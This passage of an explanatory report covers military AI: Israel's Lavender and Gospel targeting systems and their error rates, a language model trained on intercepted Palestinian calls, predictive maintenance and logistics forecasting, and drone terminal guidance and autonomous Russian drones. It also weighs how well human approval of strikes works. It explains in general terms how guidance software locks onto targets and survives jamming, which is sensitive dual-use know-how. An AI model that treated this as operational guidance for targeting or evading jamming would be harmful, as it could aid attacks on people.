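Nobody knows the true base rate either. American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Lavender's list of 37,000 also covered Islamic Jihad, so the 7,000 or more additional names weren't necessarily mistakes. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a later Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 people as active in the two groups' military wings. If the example had 47,000 fighters instead of 30,000 and kept the original threshold,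 about 18% of the names on the list would be wrong.

That database recorded about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths in all. The magazine compared these two numbers to get its 83%. Its intelligence sources thought the database undercounted dead militants. The military did not dispute the findings at first but later called the figures incorrect. The 83% covers every kind of attack and includes people who died beside the intended target, so even if it is right, it is not Lavender's error rate. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes kill 100 listed men, 10 of them listed wrongly, and each strike also kills four bystanders. Then 410 of the 500 dead, or 82%, are civilians, although 90% of the list was correct.

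### From a name to a building

To bomb a man on the list, the army also had to know where he was. The officers said the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, because its surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool, but could not confirm the technical details.

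Such a tool tracks a phone, which someone other than the suspect may be carrying. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that a militant had given to a son, an older brother or some other man. One common method estimates the phone's location from the mobile phone masts it can connect to, which gives only a general area. Human Rights Watch considers neither this method nor the phone's GPS data accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. Abraham also reports that bombs sometimes hit a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again.

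The military also used phone locations to estimate where civilians were. Its evacuation map divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each according to how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that the military used the map to help choose weapons. But Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so a family that couldn't charge its phones could be counted as having left while it was still at home.

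Another system, the Gospel, suggested buildings and other structures instead of people. Human Rights Watch says the Gospel's target categories included military sites such as tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and civilian "power targets" that the army struck to shock the population. It thinks the Gospel probably learns much as Lavender does. As a simple example of how the Gospel might find a home, Elliott describes software that suggests an address when several intelligence reports about a militant mention it.

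Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said AI had selected many of them and that one system, the Gospel, helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics told OPB that the system was unproven at best.

### Language models trained on intercepted speech

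Scores built from call records use little of what people say, which language models can help analyze. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported in 2025 that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Three security sources confirmed that the project existed. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had begun using it.

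Ordinary calls were valuable as training data because spoken Arabic is scarce online. A call in which a man tells a friend he is waiting outside a school has no intelligence value, but it provides another example of how people in Gaza or the West Bank talk. The finished model was supposed to let an officer type a question about a person and get an answer drawn from many intercepts. It might also make up an answer, as language models sometimes do.

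The army was already using smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for keywords, which helped it pick out West Bank Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. Commanders could read the translations without knowing Arabic, so they could easily miss a mistranslation. Several sources said the tools had greatly increased the number of arrests, and that a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone without trial. These sources worried less about the models' accuracy than about how many people the army could now find a reason to arrest. The military would not answer detailed questions, but said professionals used such tools in a rigorous process.

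### Civilian clouds and commercial models

Civilian companies supplied some of the computing. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre summarises documents and interviews suggesting that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for combat and intelligence work and had large-scale access to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) said in May that two reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supported.

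In August 2025, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians on Azure, and Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. He said Microsoft's business records supported "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers had not looked at the stored files. SecurityWeek went further than Smith, reporting that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping with mass surveillance.

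Microsoft kept its other Israeli work, including cybersecurity. In June 2026 it announced stricter human-rights checks on contracts with security bodies worldwide, according to Adelson's Hebrew report for Ynet, *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (2026). The EFF, an American digital rights group, says that Google and Amazon have not substantively answered its questions about their human-rights promises. An army that loses one cloud service can rent another if other suppliers vet their customers less strictly.

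*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) warns more broadly that commercial models trained on personal data spread the ability to watch and target people. The reasoning is roughly that the training data include details about people who never agreed to any military use. Users can sometimes extract these details from a finished model, and they can also use its general ability to connect scraps of information about a person. An army or armed group without decades of wiretaps could then buy or download part of the surveillance capability that Unit 8200 had to build.

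The evidence suggests that the scarce input for making these lists is a state's own surveillance data. Unit 8200 trained a model on its own intercepts because the commercial models it tried could not handle spoken Arabic dialects and OpenAI refused to give it direct access. A chatbot's training data also does not include live phone locations or private call records. Microsoft says that armed forces typically use their own or defence suppliers' software for this kind of surveillance, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

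This reply is strongest for Gaza, where Israel had already collected so much data and the local dialects were rare online. It is weaker for a government interested in people who post a lot publicly in English or Russian. Commercial firms also contributed in ways unrelated to the personal data in their models. The army later bought access to OpenAI's model through Azure, and reservists who worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft helped Unit 8200 with its own model.

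## What does AI do for military supply and maintenance?

Armed forces collect data on their own equipment, so they know, at least roughly, where their lorries are, how often a pump breaks and how long a supplier takes to deliver a new one. AI helps them use this data to plan movements, forecast demand for parts and fuel, and predict equipment failures.

### Planning movements

The best-known early tool is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which American planners started using in 1991 to move troops and equipment for the Gulf War. It let them check quickly whether a transport plan could work. For example, if ten ships carry tanks to a port that can unload one ship a day, the last tanks come ashore on the tenth day. The plan fails if the commander needs them all by the sixth, but a second berth would cut the unloading to five days. A real deployment has many such limits, and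 changing one part of the plan can disrupt several others.

DART is famous for the claim that it repaid 30 years of research funding. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, attributes this to a US Department of Commerce report of August 1994, which covered all government investment in AI research over that period. Tate shows no calculation, and he was hardly neutral, since he was a planning researcher introducing a volume of papers from the military research programme that produced DART. Later versions of the claim often count only spending by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This probably makes little difference to the total, because DARPA supplied most American funding for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

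The claim isn't absurd, since early AI research was cheap. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent only about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. But checking it would require knowing what the Gulf War deployment would have cost without DART, which can only be estimated.

Military planners now have to avoid predictable deliveries as well as slow ones. General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, said in a speech that enemies can use AI to study regular deliveries and disrupt them (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). He wants AI to randomise routes. If a convoy can choose between roads that take four, five and six hours, software that minimises time will always pick the four-hour road, so an ambusher can wait there for every convoy. Choosing at random adds an hour to the average trip, but an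 ambusher on one road will then meet only one convoy in three on average.

Reed also warned that an enemy could manipulate the algorithms and trick planners into catastrophic decisions. He listed scarce data, flawed artificial data and the need for computing power as other problems. He was mostly describing what AI could do for his command. Hlad (2026) reports in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* that the Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" meant to work across a whole theatre of war.

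### Forecasting demand for parts and fuel

The Defense Logistics Agency buys and stores most of the consumable goods that American forces use, including fuel, clothing and repair parts. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), an article on the agency's website, describes how hard it is to predict what the forces will order. Of the agency's five million items, 80% average no orders in a year. Suppliers take more than six months to deliver 70% of the items it keeps in stock, so a bad forecast can leave a unit waiting a long time.

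The agency's existing methods each rely on a single variable, such as past orders. With them, it stocks about the right amount of 60% of items, too much of 20% and too little of 20%. A forecast that simply repeats past demand is 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the one the agency publishes.

Part of the problem is that the agency sees the army's orders but not how quickly units use the parts. In Bella's example, army units use ten of a part every week, but the army orders 130 every quarter. The agency sees demand jump four times a year, although use is steady. When the army shared its internal data on parts for Bradley fighting vehicles, simulated forecasts for fast-moving items became 8% more accurate, but almost 80% of the items showed no improvement.

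Machine learning has brought modest gains so far. In a simulation covering 50,000 items, combining several forecasting algorithms raised average accuracy by 3.5% and cut the value of over-forecasts by $102 million. The agency has gone further with delivery times. It trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on ten years of purchases and estimated that the model would reduce the average error by 32 days. In March 2025, it changed 165,000 delivery times based on the model's recommendations. Because colleagues did not trust some of the recommendations, staff overrode them.

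The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) aimed for 85% "planned support accuracy" by September 2026, according to *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (Swank, 2026). *Neglect With the Old, In With the New* (Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio, 2026) puts the agency's demand-planning accuracy at about 60%, though the two measures may differ. It is unclear whether the agency met its target. It is also automating other work, and had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously by September, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026).

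Fuel demand is easier to forecast than demand for a rarely ordered valve, because vehicles burn fuel whenever they move and planners can multiply the planned distance by the rate of consumption. But the forecast will be wrong if the planned distance is wrong, and a war can change that distance suddenly. A war can also make years of peacetime orders a poor guide to which parts will break.

### From a sensor reading to a repair order

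*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses a tyre to explain three approaches to maintenance. An army can wait until the tyre bursts (reactive maintenance), or replace it every three years or 30,000 miles whatever its condition (preventive maintenance). Predictive maintenance uses sensors and past records to estimate when a particular tyre will fail, so mechanics can change it shortly beforehand. This approach does not always need AI, since a simple rule about temperature or pressure may be enough.

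Sensors on a helicopter gearbox, for example, might record its vibration during a flight. After landing, a mechanic copies the readings to a portable computer, which sends them to a database. Software compares them with earlier readings from the same gearbox and with records of gearboxes that failed, and estimates the chance of failure. If that chance is too high, a warning appears on the maintenance crew's screen. The crew inspects the gearbox, orders a new one and fits it when it arrives. A workshop then opens the old gearbox to check whether it was failing, and engineers use the result to improve the software.

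Sensors on an American Apache attack helicopter once detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. An army commander told GAO that the warning may have saved two lives.

The last step, checking the old part, is easy to neglect. The Pentagon Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that the armed services had no standard way to mark parts that mechanics had removed because of a forecast. Without such a mark, a workshop can't easily tell engineers which predictions were right.

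### When early replacement pays

A warning is worth acting on when the average cost of leaving a part in place exceeds the cost of replacing it early. Suppose replacing a gearbox early costs $20,000, and a failure in service costs $400,000, including damage and recovery. If the chance of failure is p, leaving the gearbox alone costs $400,000 × p on average, so early replacement is cheaper when p is above 5%. A mechanic following this rule will usually remove gearboxes that would have survived. At a 10% chance of failure, nine out of ten replacements are unnecessary in hindsight, but the policy still saves money.

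The rule works only if the estimates are good. In an illustrative fleet with 1,000 gearboxes, 20 will fail this year unless mechanics replace them. The software flags 16 of those 20, but also some healthy gearboxes.

| Policy | Early replacements | Failures in service | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for failures | 0 | 20 | $8.0 million |
| Replace every gearbox | 1,000 | 0 | $20.0 million |
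| Use software with 49 false alarms | 65 | 4 | $2.9 million |
| Use software with 304 false alarms | 320 | 4 | $8.0 million |

With 304 false alarms the saving has gone. Only 16 of the 320 flagged gearboxes would have failed, which is exactly 5%.

Missing data reduces the gain too. If half the fleet sends no readings, the software with the lower false-alarm rate saves about $2.55 million instead of $5.1 million, before the cost of the sensors and analysts. The American services have had trouble collecting and sending data. Army officials told GAO that they had too few portable computers to copy data from vehicles and aircraft. The Navy set some sensors to take a reading every second instead of every hour, which multiplies the data by 3,600, but its ships have limited bandwidth for sending data ashore.

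Besides wasting parts, false alarms can make crews stop believing the warnings. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, sailors did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. They responded more often in a second trial, after engineers corrected the algorithms and the Navy coached the crew.

Correctly predicting that a part will fail is of little use without a spare to replace it. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no extra parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 refuelling aircraft. This approach can make shortages worse at first, because a unit orders the new part while the old one is still in use and cannot yet go to a depot for repair.

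### What the auditors found

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, they had not fully implemented it on any weapon system, according to the DoD Inspector General. The Inspector General counted a system only if mechanics regularly replaced parts based on forecasts of failure, outside a trial. The auditors had planned to check whether the method met its goals for cost and availability, but they had to change the audit's question because they found too little predictive maintenance to assess.

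The services reported successes to GAO. The Army said it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that replacing faulty helicopter parts had prevented 29 emergency landings. The Marine Corps reported that maintenance hours on its amphibious vehicles fell by 69% in 18 months, though availability rose by only 6%.

These figures are hard to verify, for much the same reason as the claim about DART. Once a mechanic has removed a bearing early, no one can know whether leaving it in would have forced the helicopter to land. Army aviation officials were confident of the benefits but told GAO that they lacked the measures and historical data to show cause and effect. Only the Navy had developed specific measures, such as the share of maintenance that was unplanned, and it was still testing them on one aircraft type and one class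 of ship.

By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations as implemented, leaving seven open. All the services now have an organisation in charge of predictive maintenance, and most have a plan. But six of the seven open recommendations concern measuring or monitoring results in the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force. The Air Force had expected to have its measures ready by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update. The Army thought it might develop its measures in 2027.

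Broader figures show little sign that AI has made American weapons more available. Schwartz and colleagues cite a GAO finding that 42 of 45 military aircraft types missed their availability goals in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* says the share of Air Force F-35A fighters able to perform all their missions fell from 54% in 2021 to 28.5% in 2025, against a goal of 65%. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had identified critical growth in operating and support costs for 14 weapon systems.

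None of this proves that predictive maintenance fails, because the average Air Force aircraft is now about 30 years old, compared with 17 in 1994, and availability might have been even lower without the software. Money and workers are also short. In September 2026, Air Force officials described a $14 billion gap in supply (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say*). The Pentagon has built an AI tool called Monument to work out which parts would improve readiness most, but Patrick Kelleher, the official responsible for it, said there were too few workers to do the planned repairs and no short-term fix (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*).

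### Why logistics meets less objection, and how it affects killing

Supply and maintenance software, such as a program that orders gearboxes, meets much less objection than software that puts people on a target list. Its mistakes usually waste money or time, and a mechanic can often inspect the part before acting. Civilian firms do the same work. Industry sources told GAO that predictive maintenance had cut roadside breakdowns of lorries by 20%, and one airline claimed that more than 95% of the warnings it received were valid. A company that refuses to help choose targets may see little wrong with selling an army the maintenance product it already sells to airlines.

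Mistakes in maintenance can kill a military's own people. If the software wrongly rates a helicopter's gearbox as healthy and mechanics have cut back their inspections, the helicopter may crash. Officials told GAO that crews must not set aside safety-critical preventive work and must be sure of the analysis before extending the time between checks.

Better logistics also lets a military use more force. The Defense Logistics Agency's "Sensor-Shooter-Sustainer-Supplier" framework, which Swank describes, connects what troops need in battle to the factories that supply them. Reed wants to deliver more ammunition and medical supplies than the enemy can. Even an army tool meant to reduce paperwork has this purpose. Nicholaus Saacks said in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) that the tool is meant to relieve soldiers of administrative work "so they have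 more time to do the warfighting".

Maven can add targets to a list, but the number of strikes also depends on working aircraft, fuel and bombs. A hypothetical squadron has 24 aircraft, half of them fit to fly. If each of those strikes four targets a day, the squadron strikes 48. If better maintenance makes three-quarters of the aircraft fit to fly, the squadron can strike 72 targets a day with the same targeting software. An officer who reviews every strike during a 12-hour shift would then have 10 minutes for each instead of 15.

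## How much do weapons now choose and hit targets by themselves?

Some weapons find their targets after launch and have no radio link through which anyone could stop them, so no officer can review their targets before an attack the way one can for a squadron of aircraft. These weapons still seem uncommon. A pilot picks the target for most of the AI-assisted drones that Ukraine and Russia use against each other, and software steers only part of the flight. But Russia has probably begun using drones that pick their own targets, and the conditions that made steering software popular also favour these drones.

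### From air defence to searching drones

The Patriot air-defence system has long had an auto-fire mode, in which the machine decides when to fire. Recognising targets is fairly easy for the Patriot because few things in the sky move like a missile.

The Harpy, an older Israeli drone, is a loitering munition, which means it circles over an area, searches for a target and then crashes into it. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), it can find and destroy radars whose exact positions nobody knew before launch, and return to base if it finds none. This task is fairly easy, because a working radar transmits a signal that the drone can detect from a distance.

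Recognising a tank or a person in a camera image is harder, for the same reasons that Maven's accuracy fell in snow and jungle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, many with specifications suggesting that they could follow and attack individual people. But specifications are poor evidence of what armies do, and governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

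People can still control an attack that uses no soldiers on the ground. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Other drones are autonomous for only part of a flight. Some Ukrainian long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing camera images with stored satellite data, but an operator steers one prominent model, the Lyutyi, mostly by hand on its final approach. With small drones, a pilot often flies most of the route and software finishes the attack.

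| Weapon | What picks the target | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Lyutyi long-range drone | Planners, before launch | Flies parts of the route |
| Small drone with terminal guidance | The pilot, during the flight | Steers the last stretch |
| Patriot in auto-fire mode | Software, from radar detections | Decides when to engage |
| Harpy | Software, from radar signals | Searches, selects and attacks |
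| Russian V2U drone (Ukrainian account) | Software on board | Navigates, selects and attacks |

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Terminal guidance is software that takes over steering near the target. CSIS describes how it works in the VGI-9, which drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used systems.

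The pilot enters a PIN and flies towards the target area. The PIN prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting function. The screen shows the strength of the radio signal relative to background noise. Jamming lowers this ratio by drowning out the control signal with a powerful transmission on the same frequencies. If that happens on the way, the pilot can turn on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

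A VGI-9 pilot locks on to a target, such as a military lorry. In a similar system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch, a red box appears around the lorry, and a small computer on the drone takes control. One algorithm finds the lorry in each new video frame, and a neural network adjusts the edges of the box. Another algorithm works out how to fly towards the lorry. If the box drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left until the box is central again. VGI-9 pilots can still make small corrections for as long as the radio link works.

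The pilot's radio link to the drone often fails near the target, because Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes nine seconds to cover 250 metres, and without guidance nobody would be steering it during that time. With guidance, the pilot can lock on from outside the jammed zone, and the drone needs no radio for the rest of the flight. Guidance also avoids the delay in the link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds, long enough for a lorry travelling at 60 km/h to move 33 to 50 metres.

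The software follows whatever is inside the box, so if the pilot has marked a civilian lorry, the drone will pursue it as accurately as it would a military target. Once jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target.

### Drones needed per hit

CSIS reported in 2025 that guidance of this kind raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are estimates that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on in interviews, not measurements, and companies that make drones or guidance software have an obvious interest in a high number.

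If every attempt has the same chance of hitting, p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average.

| Type of attack | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Without guidance, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

This roughly agrees with another estimate in the study, that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. The study also says that guidance makes a hit three to four times as likely, but that matches only the top of the range of unguided hit rates, since going from 10% to 70% would be a sevenfold increase. The best pilots gain much less than average ones, so the software is most useful to an army that is short of good pilots.

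It is also unclear which attacks the 70–80% figure includes. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes before its target comes into view, so if 40% of drones never got that far, the overall success rate could not exceed 60%. Either most of the guided drones reach the target area, perhaps helped by features such as cruise control, or the figure covers only attacks in which the pilot locked on. The term "hit" is also loose, because Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

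Even a much smaller improvement would be worth paying for. The Fourth Law says its module costs around $50 to $100. If a drone without the module costs $400 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $2,670. A $100 module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to 19%. At 75%, each hit would cost about $670.

Other performance claims come from manufacturers. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, says its software can find and lock on to a target from a kilometre away and strike with a precision of roughly 90 cm. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero has credited its Lancet drone with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought a person had probably steered the final approach. A Lancet operator has described an AI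 aid that he can switch on in the last part of an attack, so the drone may well have terminal guidance even if that guidance wasn't responsible for this hit.

Public counts of AI-enhanced drones are old. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year, and does not seem to have published a comparable number since. By mid-2026, CSIS described target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. It estimated that drones carried out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, but that includes drones without AI.

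### Drones that choose their own targets

Most of the evidence that Russia has used autonomous weapons in combat concerns the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukraine's military intelligence described publicly in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said the drone would be a significant step if the Ukrainian reports were true, but by April 2026 Bondar had concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but had enough computing power to run AI recognition software. In combat the drones flew through jammed areas, selected targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Russia kept using and modifying them even though they had caused civilian casualties.

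This doesn't contradict the later CSIS paper, which says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. The paper uses that term for a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. A weapon can meet the Pentagon's "select and engage" definition with much less autonomy.

In a second case, on July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including an 18-year-old student. It had a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia in place of an antenna, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. The drone was probably looking for propane tanks. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could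 read its object-recognition software because it was unencrypted. Operators had directed the drone towards a particular place before it selected a target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). It hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and the debris killed the three civilians (Tu.no, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, 2026).

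The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but the recognition software is the more important find, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Both findings come from Ukrainian investigators, and these reports all rely on one New York Times article, so the reports do not confirm one another. Al Jazeera called the strike the first recorded use of a fully autonomous Russian attack drone, although Bondar had described the V2U's combat use in April.

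Two cases do not show that such weapons are common. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, said that AI still could not fully replace a drone's operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

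### Why jamming and a shortage of pilots reward autonomy

An army can move towards autonomous weapons without deciding to build them. Suppose a unit keeps losing drones to jammers in the last 250 metres of an attack. It could buy radios that change frequency, but the enemy can adapt its jammers, so software that finishes the attack after the pilot locks on to a target is attractive. If the enemy then jams a wider area, pilots lose the link before they can see a target, and the unit needs software that can recognise one without them. Each change solves an immediate problem but ends the pilot's part in the attack earlier.

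Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block a drone's signal, even without jamming.

People are scarce as well. According to CSIS, a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander. For a team of four, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% reduces the effort per hit from about 27 person-missions to about five. Training for the autonomous functions can take as little as 30 minutes, so an army can also replace a lost pilot sooner. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officials told CSIS that they wanted to take people out of direct combat but still have people make the decision to attack. Keeping people in that role will become harder as the number of drones grows,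 because the number of people available to decide will limit how many drones the army can use.

In Russia, practical fixes have done better than ambitious plans. Kronshtadt began promoting drone swarms in 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded any, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya drone began with civilian engineers and volunteers at what she calls the "garage" level, and the state financed and mass-produced it after it proved useful in battle. Such drones often use ordinary commercial electronics. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar counted in Russian unmanned systems came from US-based companies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia's minicomputer isn't sold in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets.

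However, a drone that picks the wrong target may waste its explosive on a decoy or a wreck, or attack its own army's vehicles. A commander with good pilots and working radios therefore has reason to keep a person choosing targets, at least until recognition software becomes reliable enough.

### The Replicator programme

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. It drew on the war in Ukraine, where both sides had largely improvised such systems, and was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such a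 timetable only in very limited circumstances.

Purchasing was slow. Several of the chosen drones also repeatedly failed in tests, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within US Special Operations Command. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire portfolio had moved, but in August it had already transferred the resources of Replicator's second part, on defence against small drones, to a separate task force. The new group is interested in larger, longer-range attack drones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). Its director, Major General Steven Marks, told the Senate in March 2026 that the group was working to "prove out a new way of warfare" (Marks (2026), in *On the American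 Small Drone Industrial Base*).

The group's original budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much. Congress may not approve the full amount, and money alone might not have saved Replicator. But the Pentagon clearly did not scale back its plans because of the missed target.

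### Does autonomy make war likelier or less harmful?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent. A government that attacks another country loses support at home when its soldiers die, and it loses less if machines replace them. This removes a restraint on invading much weaker countries. Between equally strong countries, it makes small clashes more likely, since losing 20 drones angers the public less than losing 20 soldiers, and a small clash can grow into a larger war. Weaker countries that can't kill an attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. War crimes also become easier to hide with fewer people on the battlefield.

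They expect many autonomous weapons to harm more civilians than conventional ones, but their argument does not rely on this. Suppose ten small wars would each kill 1,000 civilians. If better weapons cut that to 600 per war but the number of wars rose to 17, total civilian deaths would rise from 10,000 to 10,200. They think more capable weapons would make the problem worse because these could replace more soldiers, so they want countries to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield.

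Much of this reasoning applies to any weapon that keeps soldiers at a distance, including piloted drones. Autonomy mainly adds scale, because an army no longer needs several people for every strike. The paper supports its prediction with historical parallels, such as research linking dominance in a new military technology to more small conflicts, but it does not measure the effect of autonomous weapons on how often wars start. The war in Ukraine can't provide that evidence, because both sides adopted these drones after it had begun. It does illustrate a possible objection, that a country with fewer soldiers can use machines to defend itself and may then be a less tempting target. Whether war becomes more likely depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from these weapons.

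Others think autonomous weapons could reduce casualties. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the Red Cross vehemently opposes AI weapons that act without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer. One argument is that software doesn't get tired or frightened and is more likely to hit what it aims at. The Ukrainian estimates partly support this. At a 15% success rate, almost six drones fail for every one that hits, compared with one for every three that hit at 75%. Some of the drones that fail may explode where nobody intended.

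But those estimates are for drones whose pilots had chosen the target, so they are little evidence of how well a drone chooses. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks, its software may have worked as designed, because a petrol station is a likely place to find them, but civilians also stop there. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will displace human decisions about such risks. A pilot with terminal guidance gets most of the gain in accuracy and can still decide not to lock on if too many people are near the target.

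## Do the people who approve strikes catch the system's mistakes?

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not choose or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Human approval protects civilians only if someone involved can tell when a target is wrong. A reviewer needs enough time to do that, and information that doesn't come from the same source as the mistake. In the deadliest reported strike of the Iran war, which destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab, the lack of independent information seems to have mattered more than the lack of time.

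### How long a proper check takes

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. To review a target, someone might compare the database entry with a recent image, look the site up on ordinary maps and work out who is likely to be inside. If that takes an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would require 125 people working eight-hour shifts, with about 42 on duty at any time. Having two people check each target separately would double those numbers.

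Ten reviewers on duty around the clock would each have a little over 14 minutes per target. A single reviewer would have 86 seconds, which is still about four times the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on some names in Gaza.

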